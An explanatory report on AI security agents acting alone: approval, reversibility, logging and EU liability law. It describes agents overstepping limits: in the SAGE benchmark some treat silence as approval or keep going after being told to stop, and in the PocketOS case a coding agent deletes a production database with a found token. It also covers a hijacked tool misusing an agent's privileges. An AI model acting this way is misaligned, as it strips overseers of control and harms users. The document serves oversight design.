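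A Meta employee followed incorrect advice from an AI agent. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that for nearly two hours, unauthorized employees could reach systems containing sensitive company and user data. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* puts the time at over two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating, "Sev 1", and denied that anyone had mishandled user data.

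Some retellings wrongly say that the agent exposed the data itself. SentiSense's *Meta Experiences Large Sensitive Data Leak Due to AI Agent Error* claims that the agent bypassed access controls, although the page's summary says an engineer trusted its advice. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* leaves out the employee who acted, as does Tangermann's passing mention of the case. Meta's spokesperson stressed that the agent had made no technical changes, according to Futurism.

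The employee's involvement did not make the agent's advice safe. The employee had permission to make the change, so the agent's error reached live systems through a human's credentials. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, told ITPro that the agent "just needed a human to trust its output". Tighter limits on the agent's own access to those systems would not have helped. A second engineer's review of the change might have helped, or a rule against opening user data to more staff, regardless of who asked.

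The employee might have followed the same bad advice from a colleague, but the agent did take one action itself when it published the answer. If it had shown the answer only to the engineer, the engineer could have checked it before anyone else relied on it. A policy that requires approval only for system changes would have allowed the post.

### What security staff accept and refuse

Between January 2025 and April 2026, Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 people who work in security operations centers at 17 organizations, for 79 minutes on average, for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026). The participants were analysts, engineers, managers, security chiefs and people who test defenses by attacking them, and all had used language models. They suggested uses for the models, ranked those uses by impact and feasibility, drew an ideal workflow and then rated five risks that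 the researchers had chosen.

Participants were happy to use language models to write incident reports, summarize threat news and explain unfamiliar logs, but most rejected them for core security decisions such as detecting and analyzing incidents. One participant objected that "you cannot roll the dice when generating alarms". Most wanted a person to verify a model's output before it took effect, although they disagreed about automatic account lockouts. However, the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees said that it already used a language model to triage "impossible traveler" alerts, the kind that the finance employee's account set off.

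Over-reliance got the highest risk rating in almost all the interviews, above hallucination. A manager described how staff might skip one review because the model had worked well so far, then skip another, until the model was making the decisions without anyone noticing. A few participants admitted they did not always check the model's output. They blamed time pressure, fatigue, inexperience, persuasive wording and a weaker sense of personal responsibility when a machine contributes to the decision. One analyst feared that a new generation of staff would not be able to work without the models, a concern similar to Bainbridge's about lost skill.

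The participants' preferences are hard to reconcile in places. Some participants thought only experts could reliably spot a model's mistakes, but others considered the models most useful to junior staff. A majority also wanted models to err toward false alarms and leave the final check to people. If that doubled the number of requests, reviewers would have half as much time for each one.

These are opinions rather than measurements, and mostly concern general-purpose models such as ChatGPT. The participants were volunteers, mostly from Western Europe, and the researchers found ten of them through their own contacts. The researchers themselves added over-reliance to the list of risks, which may have made it more prominent. Still, participants worried most about missed attacks, the type of error that increased in Bono's experiment.

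### Agents that treat silence as approval

Approval also fails if the agent doesn't wait for it. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in 1,072 simulated workplace scenarios covering 16 kinds of unsafe behavior. Another model played a user who pressured the agent for up to four turns.

In one scenario, an agent was coordinating an urgent software fix. It could prepare the release, but only the release manager could approve it, and the manager had not replied. The simulated user said time was running out and told the agent to treat the pending approval as sufficient. The agent recorded a final decision to release the fix. When the user pressed again, the agent started the rollout.

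This agent was supposed to act only after approval, but it treated the manager's silence as consent. In doing so, it gave itself the greater autonomy of an agent that may act unless vetoed.

Unauthorized decisions were among the less common failures. Llama 4 Maverick, one of four models that judged the runs, flagged such decisions in 15.9% of the relevant runs on average. The rate was 71.6% for Llama 3.3 70B but zero for GLM-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers analyzed six of these failures, and in each the agent treated urgency, delay or silence as approval. Six cases are too few to show how often silence alone has this effect. The rates are also approximate, since human reviewers agreed with the main judge, GPT-5.4, only 78% of the time.

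Other scenarios tested whether agents would stop when told to, which supervisors depend on. Based on Llama 4 Maverick's classifications, agents continued in 12.3% of these runs overall, and Llama 3.3 70B continued in 91% of its runs.

Most models behaved more safely when the prompt warned them to stay within their authority. Jia and colleagues also suggest that, for consequential decisions, the tool itself should block the action unless there is proof that the responsible person approved it, as in Santos-Grueiro's commit-time authorization.

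### Where approval catches errors

Approval can be worthwhile even if the reviewer misses many errors. In Bono's experiment, analysts who saw a false "malicious" verdict rejected it 46% of the time. If analysts did equally well on the 110 accounts a day in the base-rate example, they would prevent about 46 of the 100 wrongful lockouts, but would also refuse to lock about one of the ten accounts under attack. This estimate is rough because each analyst saw only one false "malicious" verdict and judging an email differs from judging a sign-in.

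People can also correct an agent when they have information that it lacks. One manager told Thurner and colleagues in an interview that a model kept flagging nightly backups as possible data theft. Staff knew the company had scheduled the transfers.

How an agent asks for approval seems to matter. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission prompts. They may reject many plans because they want something different, not because the plans are dangerous, but the higher rate suggests that they read plans more carefully. A security agent could similarly ask the analyst to approve a response plan once instead of interrupting at every step.

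A longer explanation may not help. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A request to suspend the finance account would therefore be more useful with links to the forwarding rule and the recent sign-ins, and a phone number recorded before the alert, than with a long argument that a thief is responsible.

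The order in which analysts see the information also matters. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on a machine's recommendation when they had to decide before seeing it. Bono's control group, which never saw the agent's verdicts, caught 83% of the malicious emails that the agent had supposedly cleared, while analysts who saw the verdicts caught 54%. A team could therefore give analysts a random sample of closed cases without the agent's verdicts. The control group also marked 35% of the correctly cleared emails as malicious, so a second analyst would have to settle disagreements. The sample would be small enough to review properly and would give analysts regular practice at investigating cases themselves.

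## When an agent may act alone: speed, cost and reversibility

Reviewing a sample of closed cases can improve an agent over time, but it doesn't stop an intruder who is in the finance employee's mailbox now. The case for letting an agent act without approval rests on four premises:

1. Intruders now move faster than people respond.
2. Delay is costly.
3. The agent is right often enough.
4. People can undo its wrong actions.

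If all four hold, waiting for a person does more harm than good. Each holds for some actions and accounts but not others.

### How fast intrusions move

Most figures on attack speed come from companies that investigate breaches and have a commercial interest in selling faster response. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first compromised machine to another, a measure called "breakout time". The fastest took 27 seconds. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), which draws on more than 750 investigations, gives 72 minutes from first access to data theft in the fastest cases. According to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), that figure describes the fastest quarter of intrusions and was 285 minutes a year earlier.

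Some criminals specialize in breaking into networks and then pass the access to others, such as ransomware gangs. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of a year's investigations by Google's incident-response business, Mandiant, reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. But the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial break-in, so a short hand-off shows that the two groups cooperate closely, not that they do damage within 22 seconds. Mandiant also says, more cautiously, that hand-offs "sometimes" take less than 30 seconds.

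Other measurements show much slower intrusions. Sophos (2026) analyzed 661 cases and found that intruders took 3.4 hours to reach Active Directory, the system that controls accounts on many company networks. They stayed in the network for a median of three days. Mandiant found a median stay of 14 days, but 122 days for espionage and for North Korean workers who get IT jobs under false identities.

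An analyst on duty who needs ten minutes to phone the employee can act well before the average intruder breaks out to other systems. If nobody is on duty until 9 a.m., an intruder who signs in at 2:14 a.m. has almost seven hours, long enough to reach Active Directory and steal data. Sophos found that attackers launched 88% of ransomware outside business hours. A 40-hour working week leaves 76% of all hours outside it, so attackers may favor nights and weekends only moderately, but a company without night staff is still exposed during those hours.

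Agents are also too slow for the fastest attacks. In the *PocketAgents* experiment, correct blocks took 26 to 76 seconds, so an intruder who broke out in 27 seconds would have escaped almost all of them. Only measures already in place, such as stronger sign-in checks, could stop that intruder.

The need for speed is a reason to automate a response, but not necessarily to let a language model choose it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) suggests using AI to run several response playbooks "at machine speed" during simultaneous incidents, with people overseeing high-impact decisions. An automated playbook can respond to the cases it covers as quickly as an agent and more predictably. The argument for relying on an agent's own judgment is strongest in cases that no playbook covers, but testers also know least about the agent's accuracy in those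 cases.

### What a delay costs

A ten-minute delay can matter a great deal if an intruder is copying customer records, because nobody can recall the copies. It matters much less if a spy has been in the network for four months. Suspending one account immediately may even warn the spy before analysts have found the other accounts the spy is using.

Quick containment also depends on someone noticing the intrusion. In 52% of Mandiant's investigations, organizations found the first evidence themselves. In the rest, it came from outside, so responding faster to their own alerts might not have helped.

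Delay may do the most harm when an alert looks minor. Attackers got in through an earlier compromise in 30% of the ransomware attacks Mandiant investigated, twice the share in 2024. Kutscher therefore advises security teams to treat routine malware alerts as warnings of a second intrusion and to clean up before it begins. Many such alerts will lead to nothing worse, so this advice means acting when the probability of serious harm is low. Whether that makes sense depends on how much harm a wrong action would do.

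### A threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that the threat is real, D the cost of delaying a justified action until a person can decide, and F the cost of taking a wrong action. If the agent acts at once, it causes harm only when the threat is not real, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. If it waits, the expected cost is pD. Acting at once is cheaper when (1 − p)F is less than pD, or

p > F / (F + D)

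With D at 20, the threshold depends on the action. The costs below are illustrative and have no particular unit, because only their ratio matters.

| Wrong action | F | Act at once if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Locking an office worker out briefly | 1 | 5% |
| Locking out a hospital doctor on a night shift | 200 | 91% |
| Stopping a production system | 500 | 96% |

In the earlier sign-in example, only 9% of the accounts that the agent locked were under attack. That precision is enough to justify a brief lockout but far too low for the other two actions. Whether an agent is accurate enough therefore depends on the action, even when its error rate stays the same.

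D covers only the harm that waiting adds, not the whole harm of the intrusion. If an analyst is on duty and answers within minutes, D might fall from 20 to 1, which raises the threshold for a brief lockout from 5% to 50%. The same agent could have good reason to lock accounts on its own at night but not during the day.

The formula also holds only if the action works. After an account is suspended, an intruder may still have an open session or a second account. If the action prevents the harm of delay only half the time, its benefit halves and the threshold becomes F / (F + D/2). For the brief lockout, that is 9.1%, just above the agent's precision of 9.0%.

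### What the threshold leaves out

Ordinary uncertainty about p does not undermine the rule, because if losses simply add up, the rule needs only the best estimate of p. A consistently biased estimate does more harm. In the sign-in example, if the number of attacks fell from ten a day to five and nothing else changed, p would drop to 4.7%, slightly below the threshold for a brief lockout. The agent would go on locking accounts, and it could not tell from its own logs that most of the justification had gone. A threshold of 96% requires confidence scores accurate enough to distinguish 96% from 90%, and language models tend to be overconfident.

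The rule also applies to each action separately. When one nurse on a ward of twenty loses access, colleagues can cover for her. If the agent misreads an expired certificate as an attack and locks out all twenty, nobody there can open the ward's records, and the harm is far more than twenty times as great. Yet each lockout could pass the threshold on its own. A security team therefore has to set a separate limit for the group, such as no more than two suspended accounts per ward without approval.

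An attacker who provokes lockouts can exploit both weaknesses by choosing which accounts to target. F might average 1 across the staff, but the attacker would pick the accounts where it is highest. A team that expects provocation should set F to the harm from the worst lockout an attacker could cause, not to the average.

### The dispute over locked accounts

Two of the security analysts whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed disagreed about automated lockouts. One thought delay was riskier than a mistaken lockout, because "the admin can unlock it the next day". The other considered automated responses too risky and doubted they were feasible. The security chiefs in the study favored automation because of the number of alerts, which they said ran into billions a day.

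The analysts' jobs may explain part of the disagreement. The first works in-house, while the second works for a provider that runs security for other organizations. An in-house team can usually find out who it has locked out and how much that person needs the account. A provider may not know, and may lose the customer over a mistake.

The first analyst is probably right about the finance employee. If she is asleep when the agent locks her account and an administrator unlocks it before she starts work, she loses almost nothing. But a doctor on a night shift may need her account at 2:14 a.m. to check a patient's allergies or order a drug. An administrator can restore it at 9 a.m., but by then she will have worked most of the night without it.

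A wrong action's cost can be split into two parts:

F = c × t + r

Here c is the harm per hour while the action stands, t is the number of hours until someone reverses it, and r is the harm that remains afterwards. If the doctor's lockout does 30 units of harm an hour and lasts almost seven hours, F is about 200 even if r is zero. If a help desk restores her access in ten minutes, F falls to 5 and the precision threshold falls from 91% to 20%. An agent with 9% precision still should not lock her out unless the help desk can restore her access within about four minutes.

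Hospitals also have more to lose from a real intrusion. If an intruder with the doctor's credentials could encrypt the patient records before morning, D might be 1,000, and the threshold for the seven-hour lockout would be 17%, which is lower than 91% but still above 9%. The threshold depends heavily on the estimated harm from a lockout and from an intrusion, which is a reason to make those estimates for each group of accounts before an incident.

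A smaller action may avoid the dilemma. The agent could end the suspicious foreign session and block new sign-ins from that country, while leaving the doctor signed in on the ward's computer. If she is on the ward, a mistake would barely disrupt her work. The hospital could also give staff an emergency account that works for a short time and records everything they open.

### Making an action reversible

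The Australian Signals Directorate advises organizations to limit autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". The doctor's lockout could meet all three conditions, so they are not enough. The directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, advises classifying each action by its likelihood, potential impact and reversibility. It says the people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. It also recommends agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and managing a hospital's accounts hardly fits that description.

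Engineers can make a change easier to undo by first taking a snapshot, which is a copy of the system's state. A rollback returns the system to that state. Staged changes, such as Microsoft's phased rollout of sign-in rules, and caps on actions per hour give someone time to notice a mistake while it is still small. Even a successful reversal can leave some harm.

| Action | How to reverse it | What may remain |
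|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account | Reactivate it | Lost working time |
| End a user's sessions | The user signs in again | Lost unsaved work |
| Isolate a server | Reconnect it | Failed orders or requests |
| Restore a machine from a backup | Use a snapshot taken just before | Without that snapshot, lost evidence and newer files |
| Delete data and its backups | Use a separate copy, if one exists | Without one, the whole loss |

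A rollback can itself destroy data. If a company restores its order database at 2:30 a.m. from a midnight snapshot, it loses every order placed since midnight. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore wants a person to approve data rollbacks and system restorations, even when software triggers the rest of the recovery.

STRATUS, a system that Chen and colleagues published in 2025, builds rollback into an agent's normal work. It uses several language-model agents to repair faults in cloud services:

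1. The agents detect a fault, diagnose it and write a plan of repair commands.
2. The software keeps a record of the system's starting state and prevents other agents from changing the system at the same time.
3. It runs a limited number of commands, all of which must be reversible.
4. It measures the system's health again. If the system is worse than at the start, an undo agent reverses the commands, and the system can try a different plan.

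The researchers call this guarantee transactional no-regression. A failed attempt may briefly make the system worse, but the system should not stay that way. On two collections of test faults, AIOpsLab and ITBench, STRATUS had a success rate at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, cautions that the evidence for this and similar practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

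This method works better for repairing servers than for suspending accounts. A bad repair usually shows up in measurements such as error rates, which can trigger the undo. A wrongful suspension doesn't harm a server, so STRATUS's check would find no regression and leave the account locked. A security team needs another way to trigger the undo, such as a one-hour limit on suspensions or a phone line for locked-out staff.

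Engineers also have to make sure that every action has an undo that works. This is easier when the agent must choose from a fixed list of actions, because they can write and test an undo for each one, which they can't do for every command an agent might invent. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), a design for repairing applications built from many small services, limits its recovery agents to seven kinds of action. Software checks each proposed repair. If it rejects one, it reports which rule the repair broke, and the agent gets up to three attempts.

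A rollback has to reset the agent as well as the systems it changed. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that removing a step from the agent's input does not undo a file it wrote or a request it sent. Conversely, the agent can still be affected by what it read after those systems are restored. Servers that run language models often keep intermediate calculations to avoid processing the same text twice. In an experiment the paper cites, calculations left over from an abandoned step changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the text had been removed. Rebuilding the stored calculations fixed all 25. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly in long sessions where the server keeps this data after a step is abandoned. An agent affected this way might suspend the finance employee's account again just after an administrator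 had reactivated it.

### The PocketOS deletion and other permanent losses

In April 2026 PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, lost its production database. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote on X that a coding agent, Cursor running a Claude model, had run into a credentials problem during a routine task in a test environment. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. By Crane's account, it used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Staff had created the token to manage web domains, but it also permitted deletions.

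The deletion took seconds and removed the backups too, because they were stored with the volume. Crane said his company's newest remaining copy was about three months old. Railway later recovered the data, so the loss was not permanent. Most details of the agent's behavior come from Crane, who was an injured party and blamed both suppliers.

PocketOS had no way to reverse the deletion, and its recovery depended on what another company could still retrieve. A more reliable design would mark a volume as deleted and erase it only after a few days. A separate backup that the agent could not access with its credentials would also have helped. Kutscher recommends keeping such backups in storage that nobody can alter, because ransomware gangs now delete backups from cloud storage. The same precaution also protects against deletion by an agent.

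An organization can't reverse a disclosure by restoring a backup. If an agent sends customer records to the wrong address or opens an internal system to people who should not see it, the organization can close the access but can't make anyone forget or delete what they copied. Similarly, an administrator can lift a wrongful suspension but can't take back the private messages an impostor read after a wrongful password reset. An agent acting alone therefore needs much stronger evidence to let someone in than to lock someone out for a few minutes.

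### Large failures without a language model

In the middle of the night, the realistic alternative to an agent is often conventional automation, which has caused larger outages than the one linked to Amazon's agent Kiro. Critics of delegation often compare agents instead with a hypothetical system that makes no mistakes.

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its security software on Windows computers. The update called for 21 input values, but the software supplied only 20, and computers crashed when the software tried to read the missing one. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not run long enough to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

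In October 2025 a fault in Amazon Web Services' automation disrupted many websites and applications. Two copies of a program were updating the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a widely used database service. One copy, which was running late, had checked that its plan was newer than the current one, but the check was out of date by the time it applied the plan, and it overwrote a newer plan. The other copy then deleted the old plan in a routine clean-up, which left the service with no addresses in one region. The automation could not repair this, so engineers had to intervene. Santos-Grueiro's proposal that agents make a fresh check at the moment of a change targets this kind of error.

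These failures show that fixed rules can be predictable and still unsafe, but they don't show that agents are safer. Conventional automation makes a huge number of changes, and nobody has published comparable failure rates for the two. Engineers could also trace both outages to specific faults in code and fix them, whereas a model's bad decision may not come from any single line of code that can be fixed.

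CrowdStrike's outage also shows how a rollback can fail when it depends on the machines the change broke. An agent that suspends accounts can create the same problem by suspending the only administrator who could reactivate them. Before a company lets such an agent act alone, it needs at least one emergency administrator account that the agent cannot suspend.

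## Who is responsible for an agent's decision

When an agent locks the wrong person out, "who is responsible?" can mean three things. Attribution identifies which agent acted and for whom. Explanation gives the reason it acted. Liability determines who must answer for the harm. A company may know that its containment agent suspended a finance employee's account on behalf of the security team, but not which evidence led to the suspension. It may also not know who is liable for the harm if she missed a deadline as a result: the company itself, the agent's vendor or the analyst who approved the action.

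### How a shared credential defeats attribution

If a playbook, two agents and three analysts all sign in to the company directory as "soc-admin", the team can't tell from a log entry like "soc-admin disabled account, 02:16" which of the six did it. If one of the agents starts suspending people's accounts at random, the team can stop it at the directory only by locking out all six.

Borrowed credentials cause a different problem, because the log then names the wrong actor. If an agent suspends an account while using an administrator's login, the log shows that she did it. She may be blamed for the agent's action, or she may blame the agent for something she did herself. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post from the US standards institute, warns that this arrangement undermines non-repudiation, the assurance that nobody can credibly deny an action they took. The post adds that static access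 keys don't prove identity, since they work for whoever holds them. In the PocketOS deletion, a log that recorded only the token would have pointed to the staff who created it.

In joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies ask developers to give each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys. Operators should keep a registry of these identities and refuse any agent or key that isn't in it.

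A separate identity doesn't show who influenced the agent. In one of the guidance's scenarios, an attacker compromises a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The audit log correctly names the agent, so the entries look legitimate. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), therefore proposes tracking where an agent's prompts and data came from, as well as who it acts for.

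To reconstruct a single lockout, an investigator needs at least these records.

| Record | In the finance-account case |
|---|---|
| Actor | The agent's own identity, with the versions of its model and instructions |
| Authority | The role it used, who granted that role and for which team |
| Trigger | The alert's number and time |
| Evidence | Each search and its unedited result, with its source, such as a ticket anyone could have written |
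| Request | The exact tool call, including the account name and the length of the suspension |
| Policy check | The version of the rule and its result |
| Approval | Who approved, when and what the screen showed, or a note that the action needed no approval |
| Effect | The directory's response and the sessions that ended |
| Reversal | Who restored the account, when, and what showed that the suspension was wrong |

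The directory and the agent usually keep separate logs, so each request needs an ID that appears in both. Investigators can't fill a gap in the logs by rerunning the case, because the same input may produce a different action. The joint guidance also advises running agents where they cannot write to the logs, and holding any request to delete log entries until a person reviews it.

Even a complete log is only a partial answer to the second question. It shows what the agent read before it acted, but not which item led to the decision, and the agent's own explanation may not reflect how it actually decided.

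### Automated decisions about people

European law gives some people a right to an explanation. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the article prohibits such decisions in principle, even if nobody invokes it. TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law allows it. Under the first two, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, says that legislators may authorize such decisions to keep a service secure, but a company can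 rely on this only if there is a law that does so.

Having an agent recommend and a person decide does not necessarily avoid Article 22. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a bank had refused a loan to a woman whom the court calls OQ. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it had only calculated her score and that the bank had made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

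According to the legal site Verfassungsblog (2023), the court's reasoning had two steps. It first relied on the German court's factual finding that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". It then reasoned that there would be a gap in protection if the score did not count as a decision, because people would lose their right to meaningful information about the logic involved in an automated decision.

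The closest equivalent to SCHUFA in security is a vendor whose customers almost always act on its verdicts about people, such as "high-risk user". The vendor may then be making the decision, even though the customer's software locks the account. The SCHUFA ruling applies less clearly when one company runs the agent and also employs the reviewer, because that company can explain what both did. In that case, it matters whether the reviewer is really involved in the decision.

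How often reviewers agree with an agent is a poor measure of the agent's influence on their decisions. In Bono's phishing experiment, most analysts who agreed with a correct "malicious" verdict would probably have reached it without the agent's help.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined human involvement more directly on April 4, 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, which cost them much of their income, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The drivers sued for information about the decisions. Ropes & Gray's *Uber challenged over alleged use of automated decision making* reports Uber's position that a specialist team reviewed each case by hand before deactivation. The court found that these reviews were only symbolic, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

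The court also rejected the platforms' claim, reported in Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees*, that disclosing fraud allegations would undermine their security and expose trade secrets. Many security teams would make the same argument. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by a drivers' union that supported the case, says Uber had to disclose the factors in each decision and their relative weight at an aggregate level. A lower court later penalized Uber for failing to do so in two drivers' cases.

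A company that uses a language model would struggle to obey such an order. Engineers can read the weights in a conventional fraud score, such as 30% for "new device" and 20% for "foreign address", but a language model has no such list. The company could estimate each factor's influence by changing one detail at a time over many runs. It would also have to send the explanation through a verified channel, because a thief might be reading the suspended user's email.

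The table applies the same test to five security decisions. The Amsterdam ruling settles only the first, and the other answers are less certain.

| Decision | Does Article 22 reach it? |
|---|---|
| Deactivate a driver's account for fraud after a token review | Yes |
| Refuse account recovery to a shopkeeper who sells through the account, with no human review | Probably, because she may lose her income |
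| Lock a doctor out for a night | Unclear, because she keeps her job and pay while her patients bear most of the risk |
| Lock an office worker out for ten minutes | Probably not, because the effect is too small |
| Isolate a server or block a network address | Generally not, because the decision is not about a person |

Article 22 applies to a minority of an agent's actions, but these include some of the hardest to undo. A help line that lets locked-out people speak to someone who can restore their access would meet part of the legal duty.

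### The EU AI Act

Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies depends on a decision's effect on a person. The EU's AI Act bases its duties mainly on the system's purpose, and its strictest general requirements apply only to "high-risk" systems. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the organization using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person to approve every action.

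Critical infrastructure is the high-risk category closest to a security agent's work. It covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. But *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* (ai-act-law.eu), part of the AI Act's preamble, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity.

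The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, applies this exclusion to software that monitors a power grid's communication networks and alerts staff to intruders. The Commission notes that this software operates independently of the systems that control the physical grid. Software that detects anomalies in grid data to support shutdown decisions is high-risk. But the page also excludes anomaly detection that passes its findings to a human operator to check, so the boundary is unclear even in the Commission's own examples.

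An agent that can isolate machines at a power company fits neither example well. Its sole purpose may be cybersecurity, but if it wrongly cuts off the server that operators use to balance the grid, people could get hurt. The recital would exclude the agent, but Article 6(1b), which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added to the Act, provides that AI systems whose failure "would endanger health and safety" count as safety components. This favors including the agent, because an article has legal force and a recital only helps to interpret it. The agent's vendor could reply that the 2026 regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, was meant to narrow the definition of a safety component. No court has settled the point, and the Commission's guidelines on it are still a draft.

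The Omnibus postponed Articles 14 and 26, which were due to apply from August 2, 2026, without changing them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the listed uses, which include critical infrastructure, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices that already have their own EU safety rules. A system on the market before the relevant date does not have to meet the new requirements until its design changes significantly. Agent vendors often replace the underlying model, and the Omnibus does not specify whether a new model is a significant change.

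### Official guidance

American and allied agencies have published more specific instructions on agents' identity and authority, but none are binding. Booth and colleagues' paper consists mostly of questions, such as how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need, and how to tie an agent's action to the person who authorized it. One of its three possible test cases is agents that "take or recommend security actions". Its candidate standards include OAuth, which issues limited permission tokens, and SPIFFE, which gives running programs a cryptographic identity.

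The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a summary of a talk by one of the paper's authors. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, reports a summary of the comments and is still collecting more. The page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI". NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has separately asked for information on securing agents.

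The joint guidance that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, released with its partners on May 1 (CISA, 2026) goes further by recommending credentials that expire when the job ends, fresh proof of identity before every privileged call, and a ban on agents changing their own privileges. It also calls for organizations to define legal accountability for their agents in written policy, but does not specify who should bear it. For operational technology, which controls physical equipment such as pumps and turbines, it refers readers to a separate CISA document on integrating AI. Because the joint guidance recommends agents only for low-risk tasks, following it would keep them away from most of that equipment.

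| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Binding now |
| SCHUFA ruling | Binding interpretation of Article 22 across the EU |
| Amsterdam ruling | Binds the parties, and may persuade other courts |
| AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | Binding on high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act recital 55 | Helps to interpret the Act |
| European Commission's draft guidelines and examples | Advice |
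| NIST's paper and post | A draft and a commentary, with no duties |
| Joint guidance by CISA and its partners | Advice |

Advice can still have legal consequences. A court deciding whether a company was careless may ask what a careful company would have done, and a published recommendation to give every agent its own identity is evidence of that.

### Deployer, maker or operator

None of these documents fully settles who is liable for an agent's decision. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that an agent's complicated decisions could make it hard to determine what or who is liable. It could be the organization that deployed the agent, the company that made it or the person who approved the action.

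The argument for holding the deployer responsible is that it controls what the agent can do. The deployer chose the task, granted the credentials and decided which actions need approval, so it can cap the damage whatever the model does. It also benefits from the agent's speed. Amazon followed this reasoning when it blamed the Cost Explorer outage on a misconfigured role. Similarly, Article 82 of the GDPR lets a person harmed by unlawful processing claim compensation from the organization that decided how to use the data. The deployer's defense is that it can't inspect the model and that the vendor may change it without warning.

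The case for holding the maker responsible is that only the maker can correct a fault in the model, and one fault can affect every customer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model tends to mistake logins by traveling users for intrusions, and the wrongful lockouts cost each of 1,000 customers $20,000 a year. Each customer could build its own check for $15,000, or $15 million in total, while the maker could correct the model for $2 million. If the maker has to pay for the lockouts, it has a reason to correct the model, which is the cheaper repair. Makers are also better placed than customers to know their products' error rates.

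A maker can reply that it doesn't know which systems its customers will connect. If a customer gives the agent a role that can suspend every administrator, only that customer can correct the role, and it can do so in minutes. The AI Act partly reflects this argument. A company that turns a general product into a high-risk system takes over the provider's legal duties. The original maker must help with documents and testing, but under the Omnibus it doesn't have to if it clearly specified that customers should not use the product that way.

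People harmed by an agent have limited claims against its maker. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. Only individuals can claim under it, for harm such as injury or the loss of private files. If an agent deleted a company's production database, the company would have to rely on its contract with the vendor, which may cap the damages.

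The argument for holding the operator responsible is that she was the last person who could have prevented the harm, and she had the details of the case in front of her. If nobody answers for an approval, people have little reason to read what they approve. This argument is persuasive when she had the evidence, time and power to refuse, but it fails when she had to review forty requests an hour. NIST warns that approving requests by habit undermines the accountability that approval was meant to provide, and the Amsterdam court gave Uber no credit for reviews it considered symbolic. An employer that could pass liability to its reviewers would also have less reason to give them enough time.

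These arguments conflict less if we separate who must compensate the injured person from how the cost is later divided. The finance employee can identify her employer, but she can't be expected to know which vendor's model misread her forwarding rule or what the analyst saw at 2:20 a.m. The strongest case is therefore for making the deployer answer to her first. It can then recover money from the maker if the model was at fault, and discipline the analyst if she ignored a clear warning.

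To recover its losses from an agent's decision, the deployer has to prove what went wrong, and the vendor may hold the only record of the model's version, input and output. The deployer can require the vendor to keep those records and hand them over, but it has to put that in the contract before the agent locks anyone out.
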